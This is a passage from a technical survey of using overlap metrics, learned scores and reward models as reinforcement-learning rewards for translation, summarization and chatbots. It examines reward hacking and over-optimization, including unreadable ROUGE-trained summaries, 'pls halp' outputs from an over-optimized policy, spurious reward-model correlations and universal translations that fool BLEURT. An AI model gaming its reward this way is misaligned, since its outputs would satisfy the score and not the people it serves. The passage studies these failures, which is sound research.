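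Yehudai and colleagues also kept a full vocabulary, but took the word vectors from BERT, a pretrained language model, and froze them. Much of what the policy learns about one word then applies to words with similar vectors. With BERT's vectors, reward training added 0.65 points on average, compared with 0.2 without them. Professional translators judged that the system's translations conveyed more of the meaning than those of an ordinary reward-trained system. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because it includes the benefit of BERT itself. The translators did not rate fluency.

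### Fluent translations of something else

BLEU can miss a benefit of training on a model's own output. Such training avoids exposure bias. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) linked this bias to hallucinations, which they define as translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. They trained German-to-English models on medical texts and tested them on computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles.

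After minimum risk training, BLEU on medical text stayed about the same. On the other subjects, the stronger of two models improved from 11.2 to 12.0 BLEU, and its share of hallucinated translations fell from 33% to 26%. The weaker model's share fell from 35% to 29%. Both reductions were statistically significant, and each of these percentages comes from 500 translations. On medical text, only 1% or 2% of translations were hallucinations before minimum risk training, so the share could not fall much.

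To find the cause, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities the model gave to correct translations with those it gave to random medical sentences of the same length. The likelihood model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the random sentence was about as probable, so once the model had begun a wrong sentence, its probabilities did little to steer it back. At later positions, minimum risk training raised the probabilities of correct translations more than those of random sentences, so its effect was more than a general rise in confidence.

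Some translations stopped counting as hallucinations because their English got worse. The likelihood model translated a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", which is fluent but reads like a warning on a medicine label. After minimum risk training, the translation was "Do not apply to dleugner", which contains a mangled piece of the German word for "denier". The annotator rated it as both disfluent and inadequate, and only fluent translations counted as hallucinations. Wang and Sennrich prefer it because it is at least an attempt to translate the source sentence. They found other cases where the meaning improved, but they don't report how much of the reduction in hallucinations came from each kind of change.

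### Random rewards for language models

The question of whether the reward caused the gains came up again in 2025, when researchers trained large language models to solve mathematical problems. Common training methods subtract the average reward for a group of answers from each answer's reward, so a constant reward would have no effect. The tests therefore use random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

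One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that this doesn't fully explain the gains, since they found gains in Llama models too. They also found that random rewards lowered entropy through clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, but that lower entropy did not by itself guarantee better answers. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of the same model learned from the same answers and random rewards, but with different results. What a model gains from an uninformative reward therefore depends partly on what it has already learned. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

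Researchers now call peakiness entropy collapse. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a narrowing around answers that were already likely under the original model, at the expense of correct but less probable ones. This is close to the objection from 2019. In the experiments in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the collapse was worst when training used only tokens whose reward was at or above the baseline. A BLEU reward without a baseline has a similar effect, because it never pushes down the probability of a sampled token.

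### What this means for fluency

The two sides of the translation dispute disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that reward training made the policy's output distribution peakier and that gains were small when the model trained on familiar data. Both also consider a good pretrained model essential.

The evidence from the new domain favours Kiegeland and Kreutzer's view that the reward matters. Each comparison kept the model and sentences the same, and only informative rewards helped. The 2019 experiment is still a good reason to doubt that the reward caused a half-point gain on familiar data, at least when the method has no baseline and nobody has tried a constant reward.

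None of these studies tested how fluency depends on how far a policy moves from its starting point, so this is an inference. A translator that gains half a BLEU point mostly by swapping its first choice of word for its second should stay about as fluent as before, because likelihood training had already made both words plausible. If a policy moves much further, either the reward has to favour well-formed text or a fluency anchor has to preserve it. The captioners and the summarizer trained on ROUGE alone had neither such a reward nor an anchor.

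The translation models that adapted to the TED talks, trained with no likelihood term in the loss, also moved far from their starting point. Their higher BLEU scores suggest that the reward favoured reasonable translations, but nobody rated the English. Distance also can't be measured only by counting changed words, because a caption that stops after "with a" may differ from an ordinary one by just the end token, which the pretrained model would almost never have chosen at that point.

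## 2019 to 2025: replacing word overlap with learned scores

Until 2018, most researchers used the overlap metrics and relied on an anchor to keep the text fluent. In 2019, several groups instead tried to improve the reward by using learned scores, which come from neural networks that rate a text. Some of these networks are built on a pretrained language model, and others learn from human judgments.

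### How weakly ROUGE follows human ratings

Earlier support for ROUGE came from its correlation with human ratings of summaries from 2001 to 2003. In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues measured the correlation again for 13 neural systems. Five judges rated each system's summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles on four qualities. The table shows how the ratings correlated with ROUGE-L.

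| Quality | Systems that write new sentences | Systems that copy sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Fluency of each sentence | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Coherence of the whole | 0.04 | 0.15 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that ROUGE-L accounts for about half a percent of the variation in fluency ratings. Scoring against ten human summaries instead of one weakened most of the correlations, although more summaries should help a metric that penalizes synonyms. Kryściński and colleagues also checked 200 generated summaries by hand and found factual errors in 60, including one that misidentified a teacher who had tackled a school gunman as the gunman.

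The 13 systems were very similar, with average ROUGE-1 scores between 39.5 and 41.6, and small differences in quality are hard for any metric to detect. They also didn't include the summarizer that Paulus and colleagues had trained on ROUGE alone, so these correlations are weak evidence of how ROUGE scores badly broken text.

Self-critical training rewards a sampled summary for beating the greedy summary of the same article, so the important comparison for reinforcement learning is between summaries of the same article. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested metrics on 2,500 rated summaries of 500 articles, with one human summary and four from neural systems for each article. The rank correlation between ROUGE-L and overall quality was 0.27. A summary counted as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it was among the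 best two of the five for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L classed as good met that definition. BLEU and METEOR did little better, at about 41%.

A positive correlation with human judgments doesn't make a metric a safe reward, as SPICE had already shown in captioning. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) reexamined the human ratings of the three summarizers from 2017. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.13 with readability, although the version with the highest ROUGE-L score was by far the least readable. Both can be true if some articles are easier to summarize, which raises ROUGE and readability together for all three versions. But a policy can only change how it writes, not which articles it gets, and across the different ways of writing, higher ROUGE-L went with lower readability.

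Researchers commonly treat ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as measures of informativeness and ROUGE-L as a measure of fluency, but *OpinSummEval* (2023) found that none of the three correlated highly with human ratings of opinion summaries. It advises caution in using ROUGE for training as well as for evaluation.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, replaced ROUGE-L with BERTScore. This metric uses the pretrained language model BERT to turn each word into a vector that also depends on the words around it. Let $u_i$ be the vectors for a reference of $r$ words and $v_j$ those for an output of $c$ words, all scaled to length 1. BERTScore matches each word with the most similar word in the other text:

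$$R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \max_j\, u_i^\top v_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} \max_i\, u_i^\top v_j.$$

The score is the F1 of this recall $R$ and precision $P$. Because a match needn't be exact, a synonym gets partial credit. For the reference "sensex falls in bombay stock exchange", changing "down" to "drops" in a generated headline raised its BERTScore from 70.0 to 73.9. ROUGE stayed the same, because neither word is in the reference. Broken text may also lose some credit, because a word's vector depends on the words around it.

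Li and colleagues trained one summarizer with several rewards, with and without a likelihood term. They weighted the two losses as Paulus and colleagues had. The table gives the results on CNN/Daily Mail. Its last column shows the average share of five-word sequences that were repeats, which they reported for only some versions.

| Training | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 29.46 | 62.77 | – |
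| ROUGE | 33.89 | 60.11 | – |
| ROUGE and likelihood | 33.07 | 61.38 | 66.8% |
| BERTScore and likelihood | 31.28 | 66.64 | 26.0% |
| BERTScore | 30.96 | 66.93 | 22.0% |

Training on ROUGE raised ROUGE but lowered BERTScore, while training on BERTScore raised both. In the 2017 experiment, Paulus and colleagues had forbidden repeated three-word sequences at test time. Li and colleagues dropped that rule to see what training alone produced. When they trained on ROUGE and likelihood together, two thirds of the five-word sequences were repeats. The figure doesn't apply directly to the 2017 network, which was different and had an attention mechanism designed to reduce repetition. But it suggests that the likelihood term may not have been enough to make the 2017 mixed version readable without the rule against repeats.

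Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared the BERTScore-only version's summaries of 500 items with those of the version trained on ROUGE and likelihood. On CNN/Daily Mail, they found the BERTScore-only summaries more fluent in 54.0% of comparisons and less fluent in 31.7%. On one-sentence summaries of short news texts, the figures were 45.4% and 28.8%. These ratings are direct evidence that a policy can stay fairly fluent without a likelihood term if its reward is better than ROUGE.

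Li and colleagues concluded that BERTScore doesn't need a likelihood term, but their figures leave open the possibility that one helps. With the term, raters found the BERTScore summaries more fluent than the ROUGE version's in 55.8% of comparisons on CNN/Daily Mail and less fluent in 28.5%. On the shorter texts, the figures were 40.2% and 19.6%. The margin was four or five points larger with the term than without it on both datasets, though nobody compared the two BERTScore versions directly. The ROUGE version's summaries were also full of repetition, which made them easy to beat. Raters did not judge the likelihood-only model, so we don't know whether training on BERTScore made the model's text more or less fluent.

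BERTScore can still score an ungrammatical sentence above a grammatical one. One reference was "european finance ministers urge swedes to vote yes to euro". The policy trained only on BERTScore produced the sentence with "eu" for "european" and "euro" twice at the end, and scored 95.05. The policy trained with the likelihood term as well produced the grammatical "vote yes to adopting euro" and scored 90.38. BERTScore's formula lets the second "euro" match the same reference word as the first, so the repetition lowers the score very little.

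### Rewarding answers to questions

Scialom and colleagues built a reward on the idea that a good summary should let a reader answer questions about the article. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the sentences of the article that contain a name or another named entity, and hide the entity to make a question.
2. Give the questions and the generated summary to a question-answering system based on BERT.
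3. Measure how well its answers overlap with the hidden entities, and how much probability it gives to the correct ones.
4. Combine these two scores with ROUGE-L to get the reward.

The questions can also come from a reference summary, but using the article allows training on texts that have no reference. To set the weights, the researchers fitted a regression to the 2017 human ratings. The result, which they called the learned metric, was

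$$0.86 \cdot \text{ROUGE-L} + 2.27 \cdot \text{confidence} + 0.64 \cdot \text{answer overlap}.$$

Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 articles, on the same two qualities that Paulus and colleagues had used:

| Summaries | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Questions and ROUGE, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
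| Questions and ROUGE, learned weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human reference | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The ROUGE-trained summaries were even less readable than those of 2017. Scialom and colleagues observed that the summaries often began sensibly and then drifted into meaningless text, which fits the earlier finding that fragments clustered near the end. They state that all their reward-trained versions used a mixed loss, but they don't give the weight on likelihood for the ROUGE version. If it was 0.0016, as in 2017, then that small weight did not keep the text readable as it had before. Because the weight is unknown, we can't tell from this result how reliable the mixed loss is.

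With the learned weights, the question reward made summaries more relevant without a significant loss of readability. Scialom and colleagues took this as a sign that their reward didn't need likelihood training to keep summaries readable. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because they weighted likelihood and reward equally, at 0.5 each. Relative to the reward, the likelihood term had 624 times as much weight as in the 2017 loss. Larger rewards offset only a small part of that increase, since the question rewards were about four times as large as ROUGE-L alone. The researchers had also tried a likelihood weight of 0.0016 and got worse results. The readable summaries therefore came from both a better reward and a much higher weight on likelihood.

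The learned metric was a poor measure of readability. When it is applied to the average scores in the paper, the likelihood model gets 132.9 points and the ROUGE-trained one 130.6, a drop of less than 2% for text that raters scored five points lower out of ten. One reason may be that a question-answering system can find "Lewis Hamilton" in a fragment as easily as in a sentence. The two question-trained versions both scored 136.4, although their readability differed by a point. Scialom and colleagues suspected that the equal-weights version was less readable because it gave ROUGE a larger share.

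### A reward learned from ratings

Böhm and colleagues trained a network to predict which of two summaries people would rate higher. It reads the article and a summary, without a reference, and outputs a score $r$. The predicted probability that people prefer summary $y$ to summary $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}},$$

and training makes the observed preferences probable. Only the difference between scores matters, so a lead of 1 point always means a predicted preference of 73%. Reward models, which now supply the reward when developers train language models on human preferences, commonly use the same formula.

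On summaries held out from training, the learned score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.27 for ROUGE-L. This was a clear improvement from a small dataset, but only 56% of the summaries classified as good met the researchers' definition of good.

They then used the score to train the system by Chen and Bansal, in which one network selects sentences and a fixed second network rewrites them. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3, taking grammar and accuracy into account:

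| Reward for selecting sentences | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned score | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

Training on the learned reward lowered ROUGE scores and produced summaries that people liked better ($p = 0.0057$). Part of the improvement came from less repetition. Six of the 20 summaries from the ROUGE-trained model repeated themselves, compared with two from the model trained on the learned reward.

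The result does not show whether text would stay fluent without an anchor, because the rewriter stayed fixed. The rewriter's errors also remained. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promises to be on time after Floyd Mayweather was late, but the summary attributes the promise to Mayweather.

### ROUGE and a reward model under rising pressure

None of these experiments varied how strongly the system was optimized for its reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI varied this for both ROUGE and learned rewards in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models to predict which summary people preferred.

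To compare the rewards, they used best-of-$N$ selection, which requires no further training of the summarizer. A model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote $N$ summaries of each post, and they kept the one with the highest score. A larger $N$ optimizes the score more strongly, and they tested values up to 2,048. People then compared the chosen summaries with those written by the posts' authors. Their preference for the chosen summaries peaked at a smaller $N$ with ROUGE than with any of three reward models, and the peak was substantially lower. ROUGE did worse even though calculating it requires the human summary, which the reward models didn't receive.

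Best-of-$N$ can only choose among texts sampled from the original model. Its KL divergence from that model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 6.6 for 2,048 summaries. The decline after the peak therefore comes from using ROUGE to select, which picks worse summaries from the model's ordinary output, and not from a policy learning to write fragments.

For each score, the researchers also measured how often the higher-scoring of two summaries was the one a human labeler judged better. Guessing would give 50%. "Log-probability" in the table means choosing the summary to which the likelihood-trained model assigns the higher probability.

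| Basis for choosing | Reddit, likelihood model | Reddit, model trained on feedback | News, likelihood model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| Longer summary | 57% | 56% | 62% |
| Log-probability | 54% | 47% | 48% |
| Reward model | 70% | 62% | 67% |
| Another labeler | 71% | 60% | 67% |

On summaries from the likelihood model, ROUGE agreed with labelers no more often than always choosing the longer summary would. On the better summaries from the model trained on human feedback, it did no better than chance, while the reward model still agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with each other. Log-probability also failed on the better summaries, which is another reason to treat it as an anchor and not as a measure of quality.

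After reinforcement learning on the reward model, a 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a likelihood-trained model ten times its size. Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep the policy near the likelihood-trained model, as Jaques and colleagues had done for melodies.

Weakening the penalty let the policy optimize more heavily for the reward model's score. The summaries improved at first, but then human preference for them fell while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, higher rewards went with worse summaries. For a Reddit post about a landlord who still hadn't repaired a fridge that broke a month ago, the over-optimized policy wrote a summary that begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends with "please pls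 halp".

That policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the likelihood-trained model it started from. For a 50-token summary, each token was typically about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the original model. All eight of the policy's summaries printed in the paper contain "negatively effecting", a misspelled "thought" and three question marks in a row. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

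### Gaps in learned scores

A learned score has no formula like F1's that shows how to exploit it, but tests can reveal what raises it. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to human summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the irrelevant question higher about two thirds of the time, while the larger one did so only about a quarter of the time. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset concerned relationships, where writers often do want advice, so the smaller model may have learned to give higher scores to summaries that ask for help. The over-optimized policy's constant pleas for help could have the same origin, because it was trained on an earlier reward model the same size as the smaller one.

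Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, would call this a naturally occurring spurious correlation, a pattern that accompanies good text in the training data but doesn't make text good. They distinguish two other causes of undeserved high rewards. One is noise in the human labels. If a careless rater gave top marks to a batch of translations that all contained one unusual word, the score could come to favour that word. The other is covariate shift, in which the policy writes texts unlike any that people rated, so that nothing in the training data determines their scores. Böhm's reward is open to this problem because its training summaries came from people and from models trained partly or wholly on likelihood, so they included none of the unreadable text that training on ROUGE alone had produced.

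Pang and colleagues found that a learned score can perform well on data like its training set even when reinforcement learning amplifies a pattern that the score wrongly rewards. Suppose a phrase wrongly adds 1 point to the reward but occurs in only one of 10,000 test comparisons. The mistake can lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to notice. In the optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the bonus multiplies the phrase's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in their main experiments, which makes this factor about 485 million. A phrase that the original model used once in a million texts would then appear in 99.8% of them. Real training usually stops far short of that optimum, and a policy that never samples the phrase can't learn to use it. But the calculation shows why high accuracy on ordinary text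 doesn't establish that a reward is safe to optimize.

Translation researchers ran into similar problems with BLEURT, a learned metric based on BERT and trained to predict human ratings. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) reports that training on BLEURT lowered BLEU on all three of its major datasets. The researchers examined translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. Some had improved, with better word order or fewer omissions. In others, the quality had hardly changed, and BLEURT gave unexpected scores when the translation contained rare words.

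*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* describes the most extreme gap between score and quality. A universal translation is a single sentence that the metric rates highly whatever the source text is. Overlap metrics largely rule this out, because a fixed sentence shares few words with most references. A policy trained only to maximize a learned score could write the same sentence for every source.

### Metrics and rewards

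These failures raise the question of whether rewards and evaluation metrics are different kinds of things. Böhm and colleagues thought that a metric has to rank texts of every quality and type, whereas a reward can specialize in one task and mainly needs to separate the best summaries from mediocre and bad ones. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that they are the same kind of thing, studied by two communities that have little contact.

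The evidence from over-optimization supports the second view, and even suggests that a reward has to meet stricter requirements than an evaluation metric. A metric used only for evaluation mostly scores texts that someone wrote for another purpose, while a reward also has to give low scores to texts that nobody would produce unless training rewarded them, such as a summary that ends in "pls halp".

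The overlap makes it risky to judge a system by the score it trained on. Li and colleagues' BERTScore-only policy had the highest BERTScore of all their versions, as expected, but that doesn't show that its summaries were the best. Switching to another automatic metric doesn't solve the problem. The drop in BLEU after training on BLEURT could mean worse translations or just different wording, and the researchers had to read the translations to find out.

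## 2022 to 2026: overlap metrics as rewards for large pretrained models

The summarizer with the best ROUGE scores and the worst readability in 2017 had learned to write from about 287,000 news summaries. From 2022 on, researchers applied overlap rewards to pretrained language models, which already write fluent text before reward training starts. The reward would have to move such a model far from its starting point to produce the same unreadable text.

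### The KL penalty and the model behind it

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) trained two pretrained models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and T5 (220 million), on seven writing tasks. They ran separate experiments with rewards such as ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr. Their standard method combined a KL penalty with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update.

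Their clearest test of the penalty used a different kind of reward. GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a classifier scored how positive the continuations were. With the penalty, the sentiment score rose from 0.49 to 0.60 and perplexity, their measure of naturalness, rose from 32.2 to 33.8. Without it, sentiment reached 0.84 and perplexity 41.9. Each token was therefore about a fifth less probable on average than with the penalty. This is a real loss, but it doesn't show what the text looked like. The penalty alone did not guarantee natural text, since perplexity also reached 41.0 when the researchers kept it but stopped discounting the reward for early tokens.

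The penalty could also do harm. In the CommonGen task, the model receives a few words and has to write a sensible sentence containing all of them. When the penalty kept the policy close to the raw T5 model, which was bad at this task, the policy learned to repeat parts of its input. The same thing happened in a task where the model describes selected table cells. Keeping the policy close to a model that had first been trained on the task by maximum likelihood reduced the problem.

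Copying the input can score higher than writing a sentence. In an invented example, the input is "man, ride, horse, field" and the reference is "a man can ride a horse in the field". The bare list "man ride horse field" scores 0.62 on ROUGE-L. The sentence "the man will ride his horse across a field" scores only 0.44, because it matches the same four words but is five words longer. A KL penalty can't correct this if the frozen model also gives the list a high probability, just as it couldn't stop Jaques and colleagues' molecule generator from producing carbon chains.

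Ramamurthy and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate quality and fluency on five of the tasks. Models trained first on likelihood and then on reward usually got the best automatic scores. On two tasks, however, raters preferred the model trained only on likelihood to the one trained further with PPO, although the metrics favored the PPO model. The researchers consider this a possible sign of reward hacking that the metrics missed.

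On CommonGen, they also compared a reward from METEOR, a word-matching formula, with one from an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. People preferred the output of the policy trained with the preference model in 682 cases and that of the METEOR-trained policy in 587, giving the former a small lead with 54% of the stated preferences.

### Ranking several answers to one prompt

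The experiments of 2025 used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method published in 2024 for training language models on mathematics. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, typically four to eight, and the metric gives each one a score $r_i$. The update for each answer is proportional to its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

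GRPO uses the group's average score as the baseline, as Google's translation training did in 2016. The division by the standard deviation is new. If four answers have BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.20, their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 0.100, 0.102, 0.104 and 0.110 give the same advantages. GRPO can therefore give a small difference caused by one chance word match as much weight as a large difference in quality.

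The full method also limits the size of each update, as PPO does, and most versions add a KL penalty with a weight $\beta$.

### BLEU as a reward for chatbots

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used BLEU to train models to follow instructions, the varied requests that people type into a chatbot. They first tested whether BLEU agreed with human users in 889 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Always choosing the longer answer agreed with the users 65.1% of the time. BLEU reached 74.2% when it scored each answer against references from five language models, and two reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6%. (The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the better of the two.)

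BLEU's agreement with users depended on the source of the reference. BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time when given a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 60.9% of the time when given one from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which was less often than the length rule. Long references also made BLEU less accurate.

The researchers collected 50,000 training prompts, mostly for writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote 45% of the references in the full set, and language models wrote the rest. The researchers first trained the Llama model by maximum likelihood on all 50,000 prompts. The table shows average scores on four tests of instruction following, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

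| Training on the 5,000 prompts | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Likelihood on references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Chang and colleagues call BLEU competitive with the reward model. That is fair for the larger Qwen model, where BLEU produced 89% of the reward model's gain, but not for the smaller one, where it produced only 61%. On Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model, and ordinary likelihood training beat both. Random rewards barely helped the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains from BLEU can't be explained by the model concentrating probability on fewer outputs.

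Two of the researchers then compared the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts, without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of cases. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward model's version in the remaining 47.5%. The two judges agreed only moderately. The comparison is direct evidence that BLEU had not ruined the answers, but it doesn't measure fluency separately, because the judges gave one overall preference for each pair.

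The BLEU-trained models did pick up a habit of opening with "Certainly!" The smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers this way and the larger one 27.1%, although the word appears in fewer than 1% of the references. The models trained with the reward model often began with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a slight bias left over from Qwen's pretraining, and doubt that the policy was gaming BLEU. Their view is consistent with BLEU's formula, since an extra word in an answer of several hundred words hardly changes the score. A habit can spread when the reward doesn't penalize it, as the negotiation agents' odd wording did in 2017. The researchers removed these openers before the human comparison.

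The BLEU-trained version had a higher automatic fact-checking score than the other trained versions on two of three question sets. This may be because names and numbers in the reference count as matches, and a wrong date prevents several word sequences from matching at once. A reward for word overlap can thus favor correct facts when the reference has them right.

### One metric at the expense of another

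Answers to questions about a recording are usually shorter and easier to compare with a reference. In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025), Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues used BLEU as the reward to train IBM's Granite Speech models, which take in speech and write text. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 44.90 BLEU on questions about audiobooks, compared with 40.88 after likelihood training, and 31.47 on translating English speech into German, compared with 30.50. The 8-billion-parameter model gained about four points over likelihood training on the questions and three and a half on translation.

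A KL weight of 0.02 kept training stable. Training diverged without a KL penalty, especially on larger datasets, and the reward improved less with a higher weight.

The researchers then trained the smaller model with different rewards on the audiobook questions:

| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 40.88 | 65.13 | 61.50 | 64.64 |
| BLEU reward | 44.90 | 68.56 | 64.88 | 68.48 |
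| ROUGE-1 reward | 38.81 | 68.87 | 64.76 | 60.65 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 37.95 | 68.68 | 65.44 | 59.27 |
| METEOR reward | 37.69 | 66.99 | 62.63 | 70.25 |

Each reward gave the best result on its own metric, but usually worse results on others. Training on ROUGE-1 instead of BLEU gained 0.31 ROUGE-1 points but lost 6.09 BLEU points and 7.83 METEOR points. Ranzato and colleagues had found a similar conflict between ROUGE-2 and BLEU in 2015, and using a pretrained model didn't remove it. Only the BLEU reward improved every metric over likelihood training. Elmakies and colleagues report no human ratings, so we can't tell from the table which answers people would prefer.

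Part of the conflict may come from length, because BLEU and ROUGE treat an extra word differently. Suppose an output has $c$ tokens and the reference $r$. Let $P_n$ be the output's current precision for n-grams of length $n$ and $q_n$ the chance that one more token completes a match of that length. Differentiating the BLEU formula shows that the token changes the logarithm of BLEU by roughly

$$\frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{q_n}{P_n} - 1 + b\right), \qquad b = \begin{cases} r/c & \text{if } c < r,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

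While the output is shorter than the reference, $b$ is greater than 1, so any extra word raises BLEU, even one that matches nothing in the reference. Once the output is as long as the reference, an extra word raises BLEU only if the ratios $q_n/P_n$ average more than 1.

ROUGE-1 has no such switch. At any length, an added word raises the score if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1 score, the same threshold that applied to the 2017 summaries. For example, if an output longer than the reference has precisions of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 for runs of one to four words, a loose "and" might match with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.02 and 0. The ratios of these probabilities to the precisions average 0.48, which is below the 1 needed to raise BLEU, so the word lowers the score. With an F1 of 0.5, the same word raises ROUGE-1, because 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.25. BLEU thus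 rewards padding up to the length of the reference, but beyond that it penalizes loose words of the kind that Paulus and colleagues' summarizer produced much more than ROUGE-1 does.

In the audiobook experiment, ROUGE-1 scores were near 0.69, so an extra word needed about a one-in-three chance of matching the reference to raise the score. The ROUGE-trained model could gain by leaving out words it was unsure of. Shorter answers would lower BLEU, which has a brevity penalty, and METEOR, which gives more weight to recall. If precision stayed the same, answers 13% shorter than the references would account for the whole drop from 44.90 to 38.81 BLEU. The paper gives no answer lengths, so this explanation is a guess.

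Elmakies and colleagues also tried adding the reference to each group of sampled answers, much as Shen and colleagues had done in minimum risk training. This improved translation but worsened question answering. They suggest that the model had already learned to translate but not to answer such questions, so the reference answers were too different from anything it would have written.

In *RVLF*, Rao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) connected a video system for sign language to the language model Qwen3-8B. They trained the combined system by likelihood, then used GRPO with a reward that was half BLEU-4 and half ROUGE-L. Reward training raised BLEU-4 from 24.31 to 26.71 on a Chinese dataset, and by between 1.0 and 2.1 points on one German and two American datasets. The abstract's larger figure of 5.1 points for the Chinese data compares the finished system with an earlier one by other researchers.

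Here the metrics did not conflict. Training on BLEU-4 alone gave 26.23 BLEU-4 and 55.26 ROUGE-L, training on ROUGE-L alone gave 25.66 and 55.03, and training on both gave higher scores on both metrics. The differences are below 1.1 points, so they are weak evidence that combining metrics is better in general. Zero scores for short sentences were again a problem, so the researchers added punctuation to the ends of very short sentences.

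Rao and colleagues report no human ratings, but the translations they print are mostly well-formed. One German weather forecast has "gewittern" where the grammar requires "gewitter" (thunderstorms), and still scores 90.91 on ROUGE-L. They don't show what the model wrote for that sentence before reward training, so it may already have been making the mistake. The strength of the KL penalty is also uncertain, because they set $\beta$ to 1 but use that letter for three different weights.

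### Long answers that got worse

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards for answers that averaged 185 words. They started from two small Qwen2.5 models already trained to follow instructions. The prompts came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, a set of instructions answered by an older OpenAI model, and a set of instructions written to fit existing documents.

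The researchers tested ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a reward model with 3 billion parameters, and their own scorer, PrefBERT, as rewards. PrefBERT has 150 million parameters and compares an answer with a reference. They trained it on 19,000 answers already rated for quality from 1 to 5. They used GRPO with a KL penalty for all four rewards.

The table shows average ratings from 1 to 5, given by GPT-4 and, for the larger model, by four of the researchers. The researchers scored answers to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names. The last two columns also describe the larger model.

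| Training | GPT-4, 1.5B model | GPT-4, 3B model | People, 3B model | Repeated word pairs | Words per answer |
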